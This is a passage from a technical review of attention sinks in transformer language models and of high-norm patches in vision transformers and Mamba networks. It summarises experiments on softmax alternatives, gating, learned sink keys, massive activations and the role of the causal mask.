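The proof gives little idea of how long this takes, because its bound improves only with the logarithm of training time. In simulation, however, the weights did converge on one token. The analysis also assumes that the gradient always points in the same direction, and uses plain gradient descent in continuous time instead of the adaptive optimizers used to train real transformers.

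They also trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in a random sequence. Attention rules whose weights were positive and summed to a fixed total consistently produced more heads with sinks than rules that allowed negative weights or had no fixed total. But the heads had nothing useful to do at the random positions, so Ran-Milo's argument predicts much the same result.

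Their classification experiment distinguishes between the accounts better. Every token in a sequence came from the vocabulary of a single class, so any one token was enough to identify the class and the model didn't need to favor any of them. A softmax model with one layer and one head still concentrated on a few tokens, and changing one token could often reverse its prediction. The effect weakened with more heads and layers. This is good evidence that softmax can concentrate attention even when the task doesn't require it. But these tokens were informative, so the experiment doesn't explain why a sink would form at a low-information position.

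*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers some evidence for the feedback between attention and values. During training, the same middle and late layers showed both a sink at the first token and unusually large gradients through that token's value vector. But the sink alone could explain the large gradients, because every token that attends to the sink sends gradient back through it.

The accounts also differ on the sink's value vector, which the do-nothing argument requires to be close to zero. In Varre and colleagues' model, the winning token's value vector keeps growing in the useful direction, so the sink adds the same large vector everywhere. The first token of a language model usually has a small value vector, which fits the do-nothing argument better. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* also proposes that value vectors shrink before the sink forms.

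Vision transformers have sinks of both kinds. In DINOv2-g, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks, mainly in the early and middle layers, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. A second group, in the deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length. In pretrained vision transformers, setting the value vectors of the first kind of sink to zero had little effect, but doing the same to the second kind substantially changed the final patch vectors.

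For the second kind of sink, replacing the value vector with one from a different image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's. These sinks therefore seem to add roughly the same vector whatever the image, as Varre and colleagues' model would predict. That also makes them poor candidates for storing global state, even though the network depends on the vector they add.

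## What happens when softmax attention is changed or removed

If heads form sinks because their attention weights must sum to one, a head that has another way to output nothing should not form a sink at the first token. Researchers have tested this by training language models from scratch with altered attention. In most of these experiments, the sink at the first token shrinks or disappears, and the models predict text about as well as those with standard attention.

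### Sink tokens, key biases and value biases

Gu and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, using their 60-million-parameter model. They tried four additions to ordinary softmax attention:

- A sink token is a learned token in front of every training sequence. It passes through all the layers, so each head computes a key and a value for it.
- Key and value biases, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had proposed earlier, give each head one extra learned key and value with no token behind them.
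- A key bias alone gives each head an extra learned key, with the matching value fixed at zero.
- A value bias alone adds a learned vector to the head's output at every position, with no key.

| Addition | Heads with a sink at the added key (%) | Heads with a sink at the first text token (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Sink token | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Key and value biases | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
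| Key bias, value zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

The key bias with a zero value is the most informative case. It occupies no position and has no vector in the residual stream, so it cannot store anything or carry a large norm. When it was added, the heads stopped using the first token as a sink, although that token was still present and no more informative than before. Spare capacity alone was therefore not enough to make the token a sink, which supports the necessity explanation for parking attention. The result is not evidence about storing global state, because the first token in a causal model cannot receive information from later tokens.

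Adding a value bias tests a different idea, that heads attend to the first token in order to add a fixed vector to their output. The bias supplies such a vector without attention to the first token, yet the model kept nearly all its attention sinks.

The share of heads with a sink also rose from 18% to about 73%. Gu and colleagues' training sequences start at arbitrary points in the text, so the first token varies and a head has to learn a key that works for any first token. When they put the same token first in every sequence, the share rose to 74.11%. Fixing the second or third token instead moved the sink to that position, with shares of 69.03% and 69.64%, respectively. Heads seem to form sinks much more often when they have a consistent target. But adding a key improved the loss by at most 0.01, so the extra sinks can't have helped much in models of this size.

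The location of a sink also depends on how little that position adds to the head's output. Gu and colleagues kept the learned key but fixed its value vector to point along a single coordinate, then varied the vector's length. At length 1, 70.03% of heads still had a sink at that key. This fell to 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20, when the sink had returned to the first token in 25.88% of heads. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. The first token's unusually large norm also returned as the sink moved back to it.

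When Gu and colleagues let only one of the added key's 96 coordinates differ from zero, 32.18% of heads still used the key as a sink. This fits the finding that sink keys in trained models occupy only one or two dimensions.

### How a zero-value key turns a head down

Suppose position i gives the real positions scores $s_{ij}$ and the added key a score $s_i^*$. Since the added value is zero, it appears only in the denominator:

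$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{e^{s_i^*}+\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Write $Z_i$ for the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the real positions. Their weights now add up to

$$g_i=\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{s_i^*}}=\sigma\big(\ln Z_i-s_i^*\big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) is the sigmoid function. The head's output is the ordinary softmax output multiplied by $g_i$, which is always less than one. With three real positions that all score 0, the total is 0.75 if the added key also scores 0. It falls to about 0.007 if the added key scores 6 and rises to 0.999 if it scores −6. The real positions keep the same weights relative to one another.

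*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the same identity for a simpler design, in which one learned number b per head replaces $s_i^*$. The "off-by-one" attention that Miller proposed in 2023 is simpler still. It adds 1 to the softmax denominator by fixing $s_i^*$ at 0, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains.

The three designs differ in how easily a head can reduce its total attention to real positions. With 1,000 real positions and off-by-one attention, a head must lower every score to about −11.5 to cut that total to 1%. With a learned b of 6, scores of −5.5 are enough. With a key bias, the query can raise $s_i^*$ directly without changing the other scores. This difference may explain why the results for off-by-one attention are mixed. Gu and colleagues cite work in which it weakened the sink at the first token, but add that Xiao and colleagues saw sinks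 could still form at other early positions.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* argues that a learned b limits how far a head can adapt to context because it is the same for every input. Although b is fixed, $g_i$ also depends on $Z_i$, which changes with the query, so a head can still reduce its output for a particular token by giving every position a low score.

### Attention weights without a fixed total

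A zero-value key still leaves softmax in place. Gu and colleagues also replaced it with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

In sigmoid attention, a score of −10 gives a weight of about 0.00005 whatever the other scores are, so a head can ignore every position at once. The sink ratio fell to 0.44%, with a loss of 3.70. Because these weights have no fixed total, Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum after training to calculate the ratio. This test is strict, since a head with only tiny weights would still count as having a sink if the first token's weight was much larger than the rest.

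Dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum during training raised the ratio to 30.24% and the loss to 3.74. Giving the weights a fixed total therefore matters more than using the exponential function, which is consistent with Ran-Milo's sink-free ReLU construction. Another unnormalized rule, based on ELU plus one, gave a ratio of 0.80% and a loss of 3.69.

The result for unnormalized sigmoid attention also held across training settings. Gu and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the ratio stayed below 1% in all of them. A weight decay of 0.5, which had raised the ratio to 41.1% in the softmax model, gave 0.18% here.

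However, a softmax model can have a low sink ratio even when its attention weights must sum to a fixed total. Gu and colleagues trained softmax models whose attention weights summed to a constant other than one. The sink ratio was 29.10% with a total of 2 and 3.59% with a total of 0.1. They show that changing the total is equivalent to rescaling the value or output matrices, and that this rescaling is equivalent to changing those matrices' starting values and optimizer settings. So these settings alone can suppress most sinks in a small softmax model.

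They then trained two models with a billion parameters. The softmax model had a sink ratio of 45.11% and a loss of 3.07. The model with unnormalized sigmoid attention had a sink ratio of 2.46% and a loss of 3.10, or about 3% higher perplexity. In the 60-million-parameter models, sigmoid attention had the lower loss, so it is unclear whether the change really makes models worse. Either way, transformers can model language well with almost no sinks, so sinks could be strictly necessary only when attention weights must sum to a fixed total.

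### Gated attention

A gate lets a head output nothing even though its weights still sum to one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output $y_i$ of each head by a learned gate:

$$y_i'=y_i\odot\sigma(x_iW)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector at the attending position, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. When the gate is close to zero, it no longer matters where the head attends, so there is no training pressure to concentrate attention on a harmless token.

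The study compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens. It measured the average share of attention that the first token received, which differs from the sink ratio.

| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
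| On head output, one value per coordinate | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head output, one value per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| On head output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| On head output, same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| On head output, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

The gates that fail are the ones that cannot switch off a single head at a single position. A shared gate treats all heads alike. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, so it can't switch the head off for one attending token and leave it on for another. A gate that is the same for every input can only reduce a head's output permanently, and one that never falls below 0.5 can at most halve the output. One would expect this pattern if sinks exist to switch off heads like Gemma's apostrophe head, which is useful at some tokens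 and idle at the rest.

The lower perplexity has more than one cause. The gate that never fell below 0.5 barely changed the sink but still gave about half the best gate's improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between the value and output matrices. Normalizing each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847. The sinks may therefore have raised the ungated model's perplexity only slightly.

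Extra parameters don't explain the gain. The gate with one value per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity more than adding 400 million parameters to the feed-forward blocks did.

Sinks may be more harmful when a model has to handle longer texts than it trained on. Qiu and colleagues used RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, to test gated and ungated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a length the models had trained for, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. The researchers then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suggest that a model that relies on sinks to control its attention adapts badly when the position encoding changes, but they have no detailed explanation.

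Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the gating comparison in their 7-billion-parameter models, where the baseline had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a perplexity of 10.1. A gate with one value per coordinate cut the sink ratio to 4.5%, with a perplexity of 10.0, and a gate with one value per head cut it to 6.4%, with a perplexity of 10.1. Both gates removed most sinks without clearly changing perplexity.

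Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied what information the gate received. A gate that depended only on a token's position left the ratio at 41.1%, and one that depended only on the token's initial embedding left it at 31.1%. Only gates that used the token's current vector, which reflects the preceding text, removed most of the sinks. Whether a head should contribute to the output therefore seems to depend on context. The researchers conclude that a sink acts as an improvised gate.

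*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tests whether the gate suppresses the sink's effect specifically or shrinks the head's whole output. In a gated model with a billion parameters, the gate was barely selective, letting through 4.7% of the energy in the output patterns most closely aligned with the sink and 4.4% in the least aligned. A difference appeared only after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, when the most aligned patterns kept 74% of their strength and the least aligned kept 94.5%. The gate therefore weakens the sink's pattern somewhat more than the rest, but its main effect is to shrink the whole output.

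One study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), failed to replicate the published effect of gating in models with about a million parameters. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from the same architecture. Models that small are weak evidence about large ones, but the second result is a reminder that softmax produces sinks only when training makes them useful to the heads.

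### Learned sinks and gates in production models

Several developers have built these changes into large models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Xiaomi language model with a learned number for each head in the softmax denominator, and credits the design to gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Su and colleagues classify both as using a "denominator bias", the variant with the fewest parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as having adopted Qiu and colleagues' gating design. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a recurrent form of linear attention in the other 69.

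MiMo-V2-Flash also provides some evidence about the need for a sink. In many of its layers, each token can attend only to a short window of recent tokens, so later tokens cannot see the first one. Gu and colleagues had found that when the first token moves out of view, the oldest token still in the window typically doesn't become a sink in its place. Heads in these layers would then have no regular sink. The MiMo developers report that the learned bias "dramatically" improved models with such layers, which then matched or beat models with full attention throughout. This suggests that lacking a sink can hurt a model, and that a single number per head is enough to replace it.

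The widespread adoption of gates is weak evidence about why sinks form, because developers may choose a gate to make training more stable or to avoid extreme activations, which cause problems in low-precision arithmetic.

### Training without short contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also made sinks at the first token much rarer without changing the attention rule, by choosing which positions counted towards the training loss. In the baseline, the loss included predictions at positions 1 to 4,096.

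| Graded positions | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that specializes in nearby words can use the first token to limit the influence of distant words. They think this is less useful when every scored prediction follows a long text.

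If that is right, the fixed total cannot be the whole cause of sinks, because softmax was the same in every run. It would also be hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account and with Barbero and colleagues' finding that short training sequences produced almost no sinks, although their models were about sixty times smaller.

But the sinks may only have moved. In these runs, the first thousand or so positions were exempt from prediction and every later token could attend to them, so they were in effect a large supply of spare positions. Gu and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment, exempting the first five tokens of each sequence from the loss. A sink still formed at one token, but it could be any of the five. The sink ratio is usually computed only for the first token, so it would miss many of these sinks.

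The activations make this more plausible. In three of the four runs the largest activation grew about tenfold, so some position still carried an extreme value. Measuring the attention that every early position receives would show whether the sink had disappeared or moved. Without that measurement, the experiment is better evidence that another position can replace the first token as the sink than that softmax models can work without sinks.

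### Vision networks without softmax attention

Most of the evidence for relaxing softmax's fixed total comes from language models, but gates seem to have a similar effect in vision models. Qiu and colleagues point out that Bondarenko and colleagues had already used gated attention to reduce concentrated attention and outliers in BERT and in vision transformers. Unneeded attention therefore probably accounts for some of the outliers in vision too, but it cannot account for all of them, because high-norm background patches also occur in networks that have no attention weights.

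These networks use Mamba, a recurrent design that reads a sequence in order and carries a running state h from one item to the next:

$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t+Dx_t$$

The network calculates B, C and a step size Δ from the current item. In the simplest case, with a one-dimensional state and A = −1, the two barred terms are

$$\bar A=e^{-\Delta},\qquad \bar B=(1-e^{-\Delta})B$$

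With Δ = 0.01, the state h keeps 99% of its old content and takes in about 1% of the new item. With Δ = 5, it keeps less than 1%. Mamba can therefore skip an item by making Δ small, and it has no weights that must sum to one. It also stores its memory of the sequence in h, which doesn't use up a position.

Adding Mamba layers to a language model does not remove sinks from the remaining attention layers. Gu and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 88.48% in the first version of Jamba, a hybrid with 28 Mamba layers and four attention layers. The attention heads still had to put their weight somewhere, even though most of the network could pass information along without attention.

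#### Vision Mamba

Vision Mamba cuts an image into patches, scans them forwards and backwards, and averages the two results. In *Mamba®*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found high-norm patches across the background regions of images. The average norm of these outliers rose from below 100 in the shallower layers to over 4,000 by layer 23. The outliers covered far more of the image than in DINOv2, where about 2% of patches become outliers. They grew stronger with model size but appeared even in the smallest model, which is further evidence against the idea that only oversized networks repurpose patches.

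Wang and colleagues tested for global information by classifying ImageNet photographs from different groups of patches in the base model. Averaging the 5% of patches with the highest norms gave an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 81.1% for all patches and 79.3% for the 80% with the lowest norms. A small group of outliers therefore carries about as much class information as the whole image. But the ordinary patches are less than two points behind, and an outlier could also be easier to classify from just because it has lost its own content.

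Wang and colleagues then added 12 registers, spaced evenly through the sequence because a recurrent network's output depends on each item's position. The number of high-norm patches fell, and accuracy in the base model rose from 81.8% to 82.9%. Unlike Darcet and colleagues, they kept the registers at the output and fed them to the classifier. This trained the registers directly to summarize the image, so the experiment doesn't show that the background patches had been summarizing it before. The new classifier input could also account for some of the gain in accuracy.

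Like DINOv2's outliers, Vision Mamba's form in the background, have very large norms and allow good classification. They can't be there to park attention, because Vision Mamba has no softmax attention. They might store a summary of the image, though that would be a little surprising in a network that already has a running state. That state has a limited size and each scan has to pass it through every patch in turn, so a copy of the summary at a patch might still be useful. Replacing the outliers' content with an average over many images, as researchers have done in OpenCLIP, would show whether later layers use that content.

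#### VMamba

The case for a shared mechanism is weaker in VMamba, which scans the image in four directions and merges patches in stages. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) found that VMamba's highest-norm patches were also mostly in the background, but the norms were spread smoothly around a single peak, with no separate group of outliers. Classification improved as they included lower-norm patches, so the highest-norm patches were not the main source of class information. Yu and Park doubt that the pattern has the same origin as the outliers in vision transformers and Vision Mamba.

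VMamba still showed the background pattern when it was retrained without its scan. The scan carries information across the whole image, so without it a patch has much less opportunity to collect a global summary. The large norms therefore don't seem to depend on either parking attention or storing global information.

MambaOut, a similar attention-free network that mixes neighbouring patches with convolutions, has its highest norms on the main object, and those patches are the best for classification. Leaving out attention therefore does not always produce the pattern. Yu and Park suspect that something in the structure of VMamba's blocks causes it, but they did not isolate the component responsible.

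Their segmentation test suggests that VMamba's final labelling stage relies mostly on the direction of the patch vectors and makes little use of their norms. After training VMamba and MambaOut to label every pixel, they rescaled all patch vectors to the same length before that stage. VMamba's score fell from 47.9 to 47.5, while MambaOut's fell from 47.1 to 41.5.

The two Mamba networks differ in much the same way as standard vision transformers and Swin. Vision Mamba and DINOv2 keep one grid of patches throughout and have a class token, and their high-norm patches are better than ordinary patches for classification. VMamba and Swin merge patches and classify from the average of the final grid, and their high-norm patches have little or no such advantage. With so few networks this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the contents of high-norm patches depend more on how a network summarizes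 the image than on whether it uses softmax attention. One way to check this is to train Vision Mamba without a class token, classifying from the average patch and leaving the scan unchanged.

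## How language models build a sink token, and whether they need its large norm

The first token of a text enters a Llama model as an ordinary vector. A few blocks later, some of its coordinates are in the thousands, and many heads attend to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how this happens in pretrained Llama and Qwen models, then trained altered models to test whether the sink needs these massive activations, which they call spikes.

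### From a spike to a sink

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The first token's vector has a normal size until the second layer's feed-forward block (block 4) adds extreme values to a few coordinates. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, this happens at block 14.

The feed-forward blocks in these models multiply two projections of their input:

$$F(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big)$$

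Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For tokens that spike, SiLU has little effect, so each output coordinate is roughly a quadratic function of the input. In the coordinates that spike, a single direction s dominates that function:

$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s^{\top}\tilde h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

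where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s, and d is the number of coordinates. The gain $\lambda_k$ is unusually large in only a few coordinates. A token whose cosine with s is 0.9 gets 81 times as much output as one whose cosine is 0.1. The spiking coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

Most later blocks change these coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the residual stream carries the spike forward. Each block reads a normalized copy, which in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 64. If one coordinate is 2,000 and the others are about 0.2, normalization turns them into about 64 and 0.006. In an ordinary token, coordinates of 0.2 would become about 1. Later blocks therefore read almost the same sparse vector for every token that spikes, and the cosine similarity between such tokens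 rises to nearly 1.

A constant vector gives each head a constant key. The queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens in heads with a sink, but not in the remaining heads. The spike provides a stable target, and each head's query and key matrices determine whether the head uses it.

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Block 62 does this in Llama 2 7B. The cancellation probably helps the model predict the second token from the first position, because it returns the other coordinates to their normal relative size before the output layer.

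### Why almost any token spikes in first place

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens spiked. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested, although the same tokens rarely spiked at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't spike at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

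A feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it can distinguish the first token only by that token's vector. The causal mask makes this possible by restricting the first token to attending to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text, while later tokens receive an average of several value vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say that this map turns first tokens towards s. But a linear map doesn't usually send thousands of different embeddings in one direction, so the unaveraged vectors must have something else in common.

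Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of the difference. Each value vector has length 1 and consists of a part that all tokens share, of length α, and a part specific to the token. If a head gives token i the weight $p_i$, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With α = 0.5 and equal weights on 16 tokens, the length is about 0.55, because averaging preserves the part the tokens share and shrinks the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 about 60 tokens later.

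The model can't be relying on length alone. The first two positions differ by only 6%, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found that lengthening a token's attention output doesn't make the token a sink. They edited the attention output o of a token in the middle of a text in Llama 2 7B. Multiplying o by a constant had no such effect. Multiplying only its difference from the average value vector μ did produce a strong sink:

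$$o'=\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)$$

Suppose μ = (1, 0), o = (1, 0.2) and λ = 5. Multiplying the whole vector by λ gives (5, 1), which has the same direction as o, while the second edit, which multiplies only the difference from μ, gives (1, 1). The network therefore seems to respond to the size of the token-specific part relative to the shared part. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' description of the first token's output as unusually stable in direction, because in their own model averaging brings outputs closer to the shared direction.

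Li and colleagues traced the next step to a few neurons in the feed-forward block where the spike appears. One of them, neuron 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones, and its output goes almost entirely to a few coordinates.

The best evidence for the role of the mask comes from experiments that put the same restriction on another token. Li and colleagues stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, did the same to the 16th token of 64-token texts in five models.

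| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | 15.1 |

The token also developed massive activations in all five models, though more weakly in Mistral. Restricting the token in only the early layers produced most of the effect. By contrast, giving the first token's key the position code of a random later token barely changed the sink, which appeared in 92.7% of heads in Llama 2 7B, down from 93.1%. Gu and colleagues trained models with six ways of encoding position, including no encoding at all, and found sinks with every one (20.4% with no encoding).

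Texts that repeat a single token provide a further check. Averaging identical value vectors changes nothing, so every position should look like the first. Gu and colleagues prove that this happens under several position encodings, including Llama's. All the positions then have massive activations, attention spreads over them, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token falls from 92.5% to zero in Llama 2 7B. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also reports sink-like behaviour at every position for such texts. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one different token, the positions before it kept their massive activations and the later ones mostly lost them. This pattern was consistent in three of their five models, but in the other two, Mistral and Pythia-1B, it depended on the choice of tokens.

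GPT-2's sink depends on a learned vector for each position, which the model adds to the token embeddings, and a learned bias $b$, which it adds to every query. Because of this bias, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ includes the term $b\cdot k_j$, which is the same for every attending token $i$. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show that the first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into large values in the coordinates that increase this term.

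The first token received 56.3% of the attention on average in the layers studied. Replacing its position vector with the second position's cut that to 1.7%, and removing the query biases cut it to 25.1%, but erasing the token's own embedding left it at 56.1%. Llama models have neither these position vectors nor the query biases, yet they also form a sink, by a different route. This suggests that the need for a sink comes from something the designs share, such as softmax, although this experiment can't identify it.

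### Whether low information decides the position

If sinks form at certain positions because those positions carry little information, making a position less informative should make a sink more likely to form there. Gu and colleagues tested this in their 60-million-parameter model by replacing early tokens in every training sequence with random ones, which carry no information about the text that follows.

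| Random tokens in training | Sink at first token (%) | Sink at second token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | – |
| First | 27.0 | – |
| First and second | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| Second only | 21.0 | – |

In the second row, the sink grew when the first token became meaningless, which fits the idea. But in the last row, the sink stayed at a first token that carried real information, even though the next token was noise. With two random tokens, the sink moved to the second, although both were equally uninformative. Sinks also tended to disappear as the number of random tokens increased further. If the idea were right, more uninformative positions should have made sinks easier to form.

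When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a text of random tokens, 90.1% of its attention heads still had a sink at the first token, compared with 92.5% for normal text. Every token in a random text is equally meaningless, so low information can't explain why the sink forms at the first one.

Being easy to recognize seems to matter more. The training experiments with altered attention showed that a fixed token at the second or third position drew the sink there in the same small models. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed token may mostly help the sink form sooner. They trained models of about a billion parameters with and without a fixed beginning-of-sequence marker. After 20 billion tokens of training, the sink ratios were 36.3% with the marker and 10.3% without it, but after 100 billion they were 76.6% and 79.9%.

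Peng and colleagues argue that the delay occurs because the first position must also predict the second token. Without a marker, the first token varies between sequences and so does the prediction, which they argue interferes with building a constant vector at that position. With a marker, the prediction is the same every time. If they are right, exempting the marker from the training loss should strengthen the sink further. The exemption raised the sink ratio from 33.2% to 57.3% at one learning rate but lowered it at two others, from 54.1% to 50.6% and from 68.0% to 54.9%. The prefix experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the sink could form at any of five exempt tokens, is better evidence that exempting a position from prediction affects where a sink forms.

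The marker can also become a sink away from the first position. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, 76.0% of heads had a sink there and 91.8% had one at the first token. A head can have two sinks because the threshold is only 0.3. In Mistral 7B, the first-token sink depends mainly on the marker. Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker cut the share of heads with a first-token sink from 87.5% to 1.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share from the third layer on stayed at about 95%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with sliding-window attention, where the first token soon falls outside the window.

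Low information therefore seems to reduce what the network loses by using a position, without determining which position it uses. The first token has two advantages over an uninformative word later in the text: every other token can attend to it, and the mask distinguishes it in every text.

### What a sink token can hold

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token of a causal model can't store global state, since other tokens never update it. Because of the spike, normalization also shrinks the token's other coordinates, which leaves later blocks almost no information about which token is there. The position can therefore provide little except a constant.

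Unlike the first token, full stops and line breaks can attend to everything before them. A full stop could in principle summarize its sentence for every later token, but the way it becomes a spike token makes this harder. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens line up with the learned scale in the normalization step, so they come out unusually large, and heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves. Before the spike forms, they therefore take in little of the sentence. Anything they pick up afterwards goes into coordinates that normalization makes about 150 times smaller than usual, if the spike is 2,000 and the other values are typical.

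This makes it unlikely that a delimiter with a full-sized spike stores much information, but it could still store some, since a later weight matrix could amplify the small coordinates. The account is based mostly on Llama 2 7B, and Kiya and colleagues leave open whether isolation explains sinks that form naturally in the middle of a text.

Even a constant can do something useful. The value vector of the first token is short, which is why the do-nothing account treats it as nearly zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters it points away from the direction that the other tokens' value vectors have in common. If the other tokens contribute an average of 1 in that direction and the sink contributes −0.1, a head that gives the sink a share a of its attention outputs

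$$(1-a)-0.1a$$

This is zero at a = 0.91 and slightly negative at a = 1. In the measurements, too, the output is smallest at less than full attention to the sink. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, the outputs of these heads, which had been close to zero, turned back towards the common direction. A small opposing value vector therefore lets a head bring its output close to zero without an extreme gap between the sink's score and the other tokens' scores. With 1,000 other tokens, giving the sink 91% of the attention needs a gap of about 9.2, compared with 13.8 for 99.9%.

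### Sinks without large norms

In a standard model the spike comes before the sink, so the sink appears to require a large norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by changing the normalization or the feed-forward blocks in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
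| Sandwich, input normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Simpler feed-forward block (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3 | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9 | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |

Sandwich normalization also rescales what each block adds to the residual stream, so no single block can add a huge value. The largest activation fell by a factor of seven and the sink ratio hardly moved. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately:

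$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

A large coordinate can't shrink the others under this rule, and values beyond a certain size all give nearly the same output, so a coordinate in the thousands has little benefit. The largest activation fell by a factor of 25, but the sink ratio rose to 61.0% and perplexity was no worse. The heads still used the first token as their sink, so they must have detected it in another way.

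The feed-forward results suggest the same thing. The multiplying block builds a spike efficiently, but models with linear blocks, or with no feed-forward blocks, had smaller spikes and more sinks. They built their large values gradually over several layers. A largest activation of 520 or 688 is still far from ordinary, so these rows show only that a sink can form without a spike in the thousands. The spike is nearly absent only in the rows at 92 and 153.

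The sink ratio in these experiments counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. It would therefore include a sink that had moved a few places, which makes it less likely that sinks had moved to a nearby token in the runs that exempted the first thousand or more positions from the loss. It would miss a sink more than 32 tokens into the text.

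Removing the need for a sink usually also removes the spike. In the same 7-billion-parameter models, the gates that removed most sinks also reduced the largest activation to about 200, while gates that did not depend on the input left it near 1,900 and the sink ratio above 40%. Gu and colleagues also found no massive activations in their small models with a learned key bias or with unnormalized sigmoid attention. Standard models therefore seem to develop spikes largely to support their sinks, even though the sinks could exist without them. The runs that exempted early positions are an exception, with few detected sinks but very large activations.

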